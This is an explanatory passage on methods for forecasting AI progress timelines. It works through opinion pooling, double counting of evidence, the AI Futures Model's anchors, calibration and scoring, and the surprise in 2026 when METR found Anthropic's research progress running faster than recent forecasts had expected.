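Often the forecaster has only the final probabilities. The five-model regression gives a 97.5% chance of a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2028. Suppose an expert who expects progress to slow gives 40%. The forecaster trusts the regression somewhat more, so she gives it a weight of 0.6 and the expert 0.4.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

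$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i = 0.6\times0.975+0.4\times0.40=0.745$$

The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities together, after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p(x)=\frac{\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}}{\sum_y\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}}$$

For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to a weighted average of the log odds. The regression's odds are 39 to 1 and the expert's are 2 to 3, so the pooled odds are 39^0.6 × 0.667^0.4, or 7.7 to 1. That is a probability of 88%, compared with 75% from the linear pool.

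The two rules give different results because they measure the distance between probabilities differently. On the odds scale, the regression's 97.5% is very far from an even chance and the expert's 40% is close to one, so the regression has much more influence on the logarithmic pool. That influence grows as the regression's probability approaches 100%.

| Regression's probability | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
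|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 76% |
| 97.5% | 75% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 76% | 98% |
| 100% | 76% | 100% |

In the last row, the expert's opinion has no effect, because in a logarithmic pool any one source that assigns a probability of 0% or 100% overrides the others.

That is a serious drawback here, because the 97.5% depends on assuming a constant doubling time with temporary deviations. The random walk fitted to the same five models left a 10% chance of a date after August 2030, so it gives at most 90% by the end of 2028. The linear pool is safer when an extreme probability comes from a questionable assumption. The logarithmic pool makes more sense when every source has good reasons for its extreme probabilities, since the linear pool would make them less extreme.

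The logarithmic pool also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Suppose she splits "after 2028" into 2029–30 and later. The regression gives these periods probabilities of 2.4% and 0.1%, and the expert gives them 20% and 40%. The pooled probability for the end of 2028 rises from 88% to 91%, although the regression's and the expert's probabilities for that date are unchanged. The linear pool stays at 75%.

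The logarithmic pool has the advantage that it gives the same result whether the forecaster updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a new model comes out, and everyone agrees that its score is twice as likely if the horizon will reach 167 hours by the end of 2028 than if it won't. The logarithmic pool then gives a 94% probability of reaching 167 hours by that date in either order. The linear pool gives 82% if the forecaster updates both sources and then pools them, and 85% if the forecaster pools first and then updates.

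Her weights matter less than the choice of rule in this example. Equal weights would give 69% with the linear pool and 84% with the logarithmic one. In *Research on Forecasting*, a review of 25 years of studies, Armstrong (1986) concluded that equal weights are usually good enough. In eight studies, combining forecasts from two different methods reduced the error by an average of 6.6% compared with the typical single forecast. Armstrong expected combining to help most when the methods differ and use different data.

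### Counting the same data twice

An expert on AI has almost certainly seen METR's chart. Suppose that before seeing it, she would have given a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, of a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2028. She judges the chart to be six times as likely if the horizon reaches 167 hours by then as if it doesn't. Her odds become 6 to 9, which is a 40% chance.

A second forecaster asks for her view, hears 40%, and uses it as his prior. He then updates on METR's chart himself, with the same factor of six, which gives him odds of 36 to 9, or 80%. He has learned nothing she didn't know. His number is higher only because he counted the chart again when her 40% already included it.

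Pooling can hide the same mistake. Perhaps the expert reached 40% by giving the regression 30% of the weight and her own view, about 15%, the other 70%. When the forecaster pools her answer with the regression at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the regression's total weight is

$$0.6+0.4\times0.3=0.72$$

If he wanted the regression to have 60% of the total influence, the answer should have been 65%, not 75%. He can get 65% by pooling the regression with her original 15%, or by keeping her 40% and lowering the regression's explicit weight to 0.43. Both corrections require her to know how much the chart influenced her, which people who have followed AI for years may find hard to say.

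Pooling can also make a forecast too cautious. Suppose two people start at even odds, and different evidence moves each to 80%. Both pools give 80%, since they only average. Someone with all the evidence would multiply the two odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If the two people had relied on the same evidence, 80% would be right. Whether a pooled forecast is too confident or too cautious can therefore depend on how much evidence the sources share, which can't be worked out from the probabilities alone.

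### The AI Futures Model

Judgement enters the AI Futures Model through the constants, the weights on different versions of the model, and a final adjustment by hand. Its main milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the original version, which starts from METR's trend but measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. An author judges what time horizon an automated coder would need, and the trend gives the effective compute required to reach it.

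The model next calculates when developers will have that much effective compute. Growth in effective compute can slow if chips, investment or energy run short, and can speed up as AI takes over more AI research.

Each author gives a distribution, not a single value, for the uncertain constants. The AI Futures Project bases some of these on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". A computer draws one value for each constant, runs the model forward, and records the date an automated coder arrives. It then repeats this with new draws. This procedure is called Monte Carlo simulation, and the collected dates form the predictive distribution.

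The forecasters revise the constants as new AI models come out. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives shorter estimates of the current doubling time, down from 5.5 months to 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo enough that he also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

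Claude Opus 4.6 therefore influenced both the speed of the trend and the distance left to cover. This is double counting if Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because of the model's high score, but not if he saw that the model was more useful in practice than its score suggested, which would be separate evidence about what a given horizon is worth. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the reason was that the model was impressive, which could mean either. The lower requirement, together with the other changes, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

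### Three anchors

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become less comfortable relying on the time horizon alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They added two alternatives, so the model now has three "anchors" for the effective compute required.

The authors prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. With an uplift of 2, engineers finish their coding twice as fast. In this version of the model, an author specifies today's uplift and how fast it is growing. The model finds the path of automation that matches both, then calculates when AI could do all the coding alone.

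The revenue anchor uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, and it judges how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but AI Futures Project expects this to slow and assumes growth of five to seven times a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computation a company reserves for customers. Readers objected in the project's comment section that competition could hold revenue down while AI keeps improving, and that new financing deals could raise it without any improvement in AI.

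Each author assigns weights to the three anchors, and the model combines the anchors' distributions in a linear pool. Uplift gets the most weight. One commenter, quoting the model's website, reported that its weight is 49.9% in Kokotajlo's version, and that this anchor alone has a median of October 2027 and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

### The uplift formula

Lifland and colleagues also offer a simple version of the uplift anchor that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

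$$u(t)=1+(u_0-1)\,2^{t/D}$$

Here u₀ is today's uplift and D is the doubling time of the excess. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

$$t=D\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or just over 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

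The table changes one number at a time. The alternative values all come from evidence or models that the authors mention.

| Change | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The authors prefer this anchor to time horizons because the value an automated coder would need is clearer, and because they think the growth is closer to exponential. A METR researcher made a similar case in February 2026, arguing that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow a forecast far more than time horizons do. In the table, the date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure, and fairly little on the required uplift.

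Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. It is the bottom of a METR study's range of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the high end, an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Kwa (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic's staff were producing to estimate that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output, not just their coding speed. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

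AI Futures Project says *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI software research in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its first study of AI's effect on programmers.

There is even less evidence for the doubling time. It comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, which found an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate to five months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose sense is that progress is slower.

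Two surveys can't show whether the growth is exponential, and these two also differ in method. The earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. The authors argue that staff probably exaggerate the benefits of AI, but that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration is growing. That holds if staff overstate the uplift's excess over 1 by the same factor each time. If they overstate the whole uplift by 20%, the true figures are 1.04 and 3.33, and the excess grew 56-fold rather than twelvefold.

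A reader raised a more basic objection to the anchor, which is that uplift measures how much AI helps human programmers, whereas an automated coder has to work without them. If a human must still do one essential step, a large speed-up elsewhere doesn't remove the need for that human. Someone replied that they expected AI to take on more and more of the work in a continuous transition, which would make uplift a fair measure of how much is left. The two surveys can't settle this, because both come from a period when human programmers were still necessary.

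### Three authors, one model

The authors all use the same model but choose their own constants, weights and final adjustments. As of August 2026, these are their forecasts for an automated coder.

| Author | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

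The early ends of the forecasts are within five months of each other, the medians are about two years apart, and the late ends differ by 40 years. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of a date after April 2030, while Lifland gives almost 50%. The forecasters largely agree that an automated coder could arrive soon, but they disagree about how likely a delay of decades is.

A reader who wants one number can pool the forecasts. Kokotajlo gives just under 90% by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Lifland 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives about 66% and the logarithmic pool about 70%. The two results are close because none of the three probabilities is extreme. But the forecasts aren't independent, since the authors share a model and discuss its inputs, and Kokotajlo took part of his doubling time from Lifland.

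AI Futures Project also says that all three forecasts assume progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Pooling them with a forecast of when an automated coder will actually arrive means averaging answers to two different questions.

### Do three agreeing anchors make a forecast safer?

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors. He writes that he guessed the constants before seeing the results, and he takes the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

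How much more confident he should be depends on whether the anchors would tend to be wrong together. If three estimates have the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{3}(1+2\rho)$$

If three estimates are uncorrelated, their average has a standard deviation 42% lower than that of a single estimate. With a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%, and the three estimates provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

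The correlation is probably high, for two reasons. First, the anchors only determine how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the same model then calculates when developers will have it. If that calculation is wrong, all three dates are wrong in the same direction. Second, the anchors draw on the same few AI systems. When Anthropic releases a better coding model, the model has a longer time horizon, Anthropic's staff report a larger speed-up, and its customers spend more.

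One person also chose the constants for all three anchors, and he already had a view on the date. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing constants, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift formula before he set his uplift constants.

The agreement between the three dates is still some evidence that the time-horizon requirement isn't badly wrong. An automated coder might need a time horizon of a month or a century, but the revenue anchor doesn't depend on which is right, so a large error in the requirement would probably have put the dates far apart. The agreement is little evidence against errors that the anchors share, such as overlooking a coming slowdown in computation.

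Kokotajlo also moved his final date one month earlier because of a fourth comparison, between real events and the *AI 2027* scenario. He estimates that progress is running at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put an automated coder in mid-2027. One measure in that comparison is how much AI speeds up AI software research as a whole. This is different from coding uplift, which has about half the weight in his main forecast, but the two are related, so the adjustment may count some evidence twice. At one month, it is too small for that to matter much.

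### Adjusting the output by hand

Lifland and Halstead made larger changes. Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%, partly because poor judgement or unreliable behaviour might limit AI systems' usefulness even as their technical skill improves.

Lifland has adjusted the model's output since its first version. In December 2025, he moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model might contain mistakes that nobody had found yet. He also expected a shortage of training data, which the model doesn't represent, to slow progress. In support, he cited his earlier adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, which had given a median of December 2028 with his settings. He had chosen 2030 instead, and by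 late 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

That example now looks less convincing. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, to arrive in 2027. Neither milestone has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether his adjustments made the forecasts better or worse.

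Research on other kinds of forecasts gives reasons for caution. Armstrong reviewed the old advice that experts should not revise the output of objective methods. The advice came from psychological studies in which such revisions reduced accuracy, but some later studies of economic forecasts had found that revisions helped. Armstrong suggested that experts often know more about the current situation than the model's data show, because the latest data haven't arrived, but are no better than the model at predicting how it will change. He therefore recommended that they correct only the starting point by hand, and put any judgement about future change into the model before running it.

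By this standard, Kokotajlo may use judgement to choose today's uplift and its doubling time before the calculation, but Lifland shouldn't add a year and a half to the result afterwards.

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Armstrong asked 20 business students how thick a sheet of paper would be after 40 folds, after showing them the first eight. Thirteen answered less than a foot, and nobody answered more than 2,000 miles. The correct answer is about 68,000 miles (110,000 kilometres) for paper a tenth of a millimetre thick. A forecaster may be making the same mistake when an exponential trend gives a date that feels too early and they move it later.

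However, Armstrong also found that forecasts usually improve when the forecaster extends only part of a trend. This supports a later date than the straight line gives, but through a fixed rule instead of a personal adjustment. His advice is also hard to apply to Lifland's main concern, which is that the model itself may be wrong. A forecaster can widen the distribution of a constant before running the model, but no constant represents that possibility. The objective methods in Armstrong's review often had long records behind them, whereas the AI Futures Model has had to rely on a short trend and guesses.

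More recently, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, organised the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether people and statistical models forecast better together. In a 2019 trial, one team randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of its website. One version showed historical data, another added a model's forecasts, and a third also let people change the model's settings. The model's forecasts were available for 177 of the 398 questions, which covered subjects such as elections, disease outbreaks and interest rates.

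Seeing the model's forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. People rarely used the option to change the model's settings, and the option did not make them more accurate on the questions that had data charts. These results suggest that a good forecaster can do better by starting from a model than by using her judgement alone, but they don't show that her changes made the model's forecasts more accurate.

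The team also combined everyone's answers with the models' forecasts. It measured error as the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. Its best combination had an average error about 10% lower than the best combination from a separate group that saw neither charts nor models. Almost all of that gain came from adding more people and combining their answers better. The models contributed only about 3% of it at this final stage, but they may have contributed more through the participants' answers, because many participants had already seen the models' forecasts.

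The competition's questions stayed open for an average of 87 days, and the team could use the results to learn how much weight to give each model. On questions with a clear data series, the team's best combination gave a model as much weight as eight average forecasters. Nobody can calculate such a weight for a forecast of when an automated coder will arrive, because there are no past arrivals to score the models against. A forecaster can still publish the model's output alongside her final distribution, as Lifland and Halstead do, so that others can later score her adjustment separately from the model.

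## Checking whether the probabilities hold up

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it happens, because about one in ten such events should happen. To check her probabilities, a reader needs a set of her forecasts with known outcomes. Few AI timeline forecasts have outcomes yet, so forecasters test their methods on nearer-term targets, such as the time horizon of the next model.

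### Coverage, position and score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster predicts the horizons of five models before their release. Each forecast is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one doubling, so the 80% interval runs from the median divided by 2.4 to 2.4 times the median.

| Model | Median (hours) | 80% interval (hours) | Result (hours) | Position of the result |
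|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.6 to 9.7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| B | 6 | 2.5 to 14.6 | 15 | 0.91 |
| C | 8 | 3.3 to 19.4 | 12 | 0.72 |
| D | 12 | 4.9 to 29.2 | 36 | 0.94 |
| E | 16 | 6.6 to 38.9 | 28 | 0.79 |

Interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. The forecaster's 80% intervals contained three in five results, or 60%, whereas well-calibrated ones would contain 80% over the long run.

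The last column gives the probability integral transform, u = F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the result. It measures the result's position in the forecast distribution, with 0.5 at the median. If the distributions are sound, the positions spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. They bunch at both ends when the distributions are too narrow, in the middle when they are too wide, and near 1 when the forecasts are too low. Her five positions average 0.74. A forecaster with sound distributions would get an average at least that far from 0.5 about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that her medians are too low, which the coverage count doesn't show.

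A forecaster can pass both checks and still know very little, by giving the same wide distribution every time. A scoring rule also rewards her for putting more probability near the result. The logarithmic score is

$$S=\log_2 p(y)$$

where p(y) is the probability she gave to what happened, or the density if the outcome is a quantity such as a horizon. Higher scores are better. The rule is proper, which means that she gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, she expects 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3, or −0.88. Claiming 90% would lower this to −1.10, and claiming 50% would lower it to −1. A rule that simply paid her the probability she had given to the outcome would be improper, because she would do best by claiming 100%.

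The logarithmic score also fits Bayes' rule. If one forecaster's total is a point higher than another's, a reader should double the odds that the first forecaster's distributions are the right ones.

### How little five results prove

A forecaster whose 80% intervals are well calibrated gets five out of five right 33% of the time, four right 41% of the time, and three or fewer right 26% of the time. Three hits in five is therefore weak evidence against her. Four or five hits would be weak evidence for her, because someone whose "80%" intervals contain only half the results still does that well 19% of the time.

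It takes around 40 independent forecasts to distinguish a forecaster with 80% coverage from one with 60%. A reader who accepts forecasters with at least 29 hits in 40 and rejects the rest will misjudge each type slightly less than one time in ten.

AI forecasts are rarely independent. Suppose the five forecasts above all depend on a single trend, so that they succeed or fail together. A sound forecaster then has a 20% chance of missing all five, compared with about 1 in 3,000 if the forecasts were independent. Five misses would therefore be no stronger evidence against the forecaster than one.

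Anyone who extended the trends of early 2024 had a similar problem. Epoch AI found that growth in its index of benchmark scores accelerated by 90% that April, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. In another analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress, apparently because developers had begun training reasoning models. A forecaster who had extended a straight line on each of those three would have been wrong on all of them for the same reason.

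### The five-model fit and Claude Opus 4.6

The regression on five models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, gives a forecast for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, 1,059 days after GPT-4. The fitted value for that date is 8.73 on the base-2 log scale, or about 7.1 hours. With terms of 1, 0.2 and 0.25 under the root, the standard error of the forecast is 0.42 doublings. The 80% interval runs from 4.4 to 11.4 hours.

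METR's estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 0.76 doublings, or 1.81 standard errors, above the line. That puts it at the 92nd percentile of a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, just outside the 80% interval and well inside the 95% interval of 2.8 to 17.8 hours. If the fit were right, a result at least this far from the median in either direction would happen about one time in six.

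The comparison mixes two versions of METR's calculations. The five inputs date from January, before METR corrected its curve fitting in March, while the figure of 11 hours 59 minutes includes the correction. The table shows how much this and other choices matter.

| Comparison | Median of the fit (hours) | Opus 4.6 (hours) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January inputs, corrected result | 7.1 | 12.0 | 0.92 |
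| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered by 20% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.97 |
| January inputs, METR's earlier estimate of about 14 hours | 7.1 | 14 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 left out of the fit | 9.1 | 12.0 | 0.74 |
| Public tasks left out of the result | 7.1 | 7.2 | 0.52 |
| Public tasks left out and noise in task times corrected | 7.1 | 5.3 | 0.20 |

The fit and the result are more comparable in the second and third rows, and the miss is larger there. The 20% is the largest reduction METR's correction made for any recent model, so the second row is an upper limit. The miss disappears in the last two rows, but the same changes would probably lower some of the five inputs too. Anyone who runs this test now already knows the result and could make the fit look better or worse by choosing which models to include.

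The test is even weaker evidence about the distant dates. The random walk fitted to the same five models has a median of 7.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and the result falls at its 87th percentile. Its density at the result is 0.28 per doubling, compared with 0.20 for the regression, so its score is about half a point higher. A reader who considered the two equally likely before the test would now give the random walk a 58% probability. The test only slightly favors one over the other, although their 95% intervals for one-month AI end more than 20 years apart, around 2050 for the random walk and in December 2028 for the regression.

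Different growth rates are nearly as hard to tell apart over such a short period. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 73 days before Opus 4.6. Extending its horizon over those 73 days gives 6.9 hours at METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, and 9.4 hours at the fastest, 89 days. The two rates lead to dates for one-month AI that are 17 months apart, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, includes both horizon forecasts.

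### Experts and models on the costs of energy

Energy costs provide a better test, because experts and models have both forecast them and many of the target dates have passed. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) covers six energy technologies with both expert forecasts and observed costs. It compares costs in 2019 with the expert forecasts and with the forecasts that models would have made from various past years. Some of the models extended a cost trend over time, and others tied cost to how much of the technology people had installed.

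In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, the models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. But both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this shared error to a probable structural change in the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces.

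They also forecast the 2030 costs of ten technologies. The experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The models gave lower costs than the experts for more modular technologies, which manufacturers make in many small units, and higher costs for less modular ones. These forecasts can't be scored until 2030.

The experts' ranges were too narrow, and this is the result most likely to apply to AI. Earlier comparisons of interviews with questionnaires had found only that some experts give wider ranges than others, but here the ranges could be checked against the 2019 costs. AI researchers who fill in an online questionnaire have no obvious protection against the same error.

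The cost models' advantage is harder to transfer to AI timelines. A cost model can draw on a long yearly series, and hindcasts such as Farmer and Lafond's, which covered 53 technologies, show how wide its intervals need to be. A forecast fitted to five AI models has no such series and no hindcasts to set its intervals. The six technologies also shared a period and a set of policies, so one structural change may account for most of the misses.

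Experts and models missed in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. Pooling METR's trend with experts' views to forecast AI progress has the same problem if both leave out the same cause of faster or slower progress. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* recommends that future methods account better for structural change and for correlations between technologies.

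### What the LEAP panel expected

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people from AI companies and policy organisations. The panel, known as LEAP, collects forecasts that people will eventually be able to score. For many questions, each expert gives 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. If an expert's distributions are well calibrated, about half the results should fall between the 25% and 75% quantiles.

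Most of the headline questions concern 2030 or 2040, so few of the panel's forecasts can be checked yet, but one can already be compared with a reported result. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% on the benchmark's first three tiers. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier. Such a system would presumably also exceed 75% on the easier tiers, four years before 2030.

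The experts' medians were therefore probably much too low on this question. Their intervals may still have been wide enough, because an expert with a median of 75% may have given a fair chance to 95%. Murphy and colleagues found that, across the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. A pooled distribution could contain the result even if most individual ones missed it.

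Mathematics problems with checkable answers may also be a poor guide to the panel's other questions. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, but the actual share will depend on employers and workers as well as on what AI can do. The experts saw a baseline of 2% for this share, but a later version of the same research put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A forecaster can miss a target like this because the researchers have changed how they measure it.

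### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has checked its scenario *AI 2027* against events. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. Comparing the scenario with events can show whether progress is faster or slower than in the story, but not whether the authors' probabilities were calibrated, because a scenario contains no probabilities.

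In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The overall pace in 2025 was about 0.65. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to about 0.75.

The individual predictions varied widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
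| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall grade for such a list depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and got overall figures from 0.58 to 0.66, depending on the type of average. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They prefer the grouped figures, and grouping stops several related predictions from counting as separate tests, though the choice changes the median by as much as 0.18.

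The time-horizon prediction has two grades because of a graphing error. METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which was the only one a reader in 2025 would have seen. Publishing the quantiles as numbers, with a date, prevents this sort of dispute.

Other forecasters made errors in both directions that year. Respondents to a separate survey, also reported by Lifland and Kokotajlo, expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The coding test alone would have made them look too optimistic about AI.

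### The November 2026 surprise

The largest recent forecasting error concerns METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on the logarithmic scale gives about the same number, 2^0.8, or 1.74.

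They had updated their own forecasts less than three months before. Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

A well-calibrated forecaster gets a result in the top 4% of her distribution one time in 25, and if she makes 20 independent forecasts, she has a 56% chance of at least one such result. The AI Futures Model produces many numbers, and critics naturally notice the worst miss. But this miss matters more than most, because the model's later dates depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research.

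The result is also an estimate, and at the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same 80% share would put AI's part at about 1.2 or 2.4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's team was not unanimous. The published interval for the benchmark index, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Changing METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

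#### Filtering the simulations

Lifland and colleagues responded by filtering their simulations. They left the model and its distributions for the constants unchanged, discarded every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match 1.7, and based the forecast on the remaining runs. This is a rough form of Bayes' rule that gives full weight to runs that match the data and none to the rest.

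They also extended several trends without the full model. The target in all cases is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model filtered to a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Same, and also filtered to 1.2 in May 2026 | later than February 2027 |
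| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. After considering these results, the three forecasters each thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

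A weakness of filtering to one speed-up is that the new forecast comes from a small and unusual part of the old distribution, since fewer than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version reached 1.7. The authors thought that part so unlikely that they had little reason to shape it carefully. For example, adding one more measurement, from May, removed many runs that had reached 1.7 by a different path and moved the forecast later (second row of the table).

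The agreement between the methods provides limited support because several of them use METR's report or the answers of Anthropic's own staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence about the company's overall pace.

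#### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR gave Anthropic the right to remove non-public information from METR's report in exchange for access. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR submitted about 100 pages based on internal test scores, training data and around 15 staff interviews. The material Anthropic removed includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis. That will give outsiders more to examine, though it will come from the same company and probably use the same data.

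METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An outside forecaster should therefore give METR's estimate some weight as the opinion of a well-informed group, but less than she would give a measurement she could repeat.

The missing information also helps explain why the August forecasts were wrong. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks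 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside experts who didn't use the AI Futures Model made a similar error. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised, but a reader can't score that claim without a probability recorded beforehand.

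### Bad luck, a wrong constant or a wrong model

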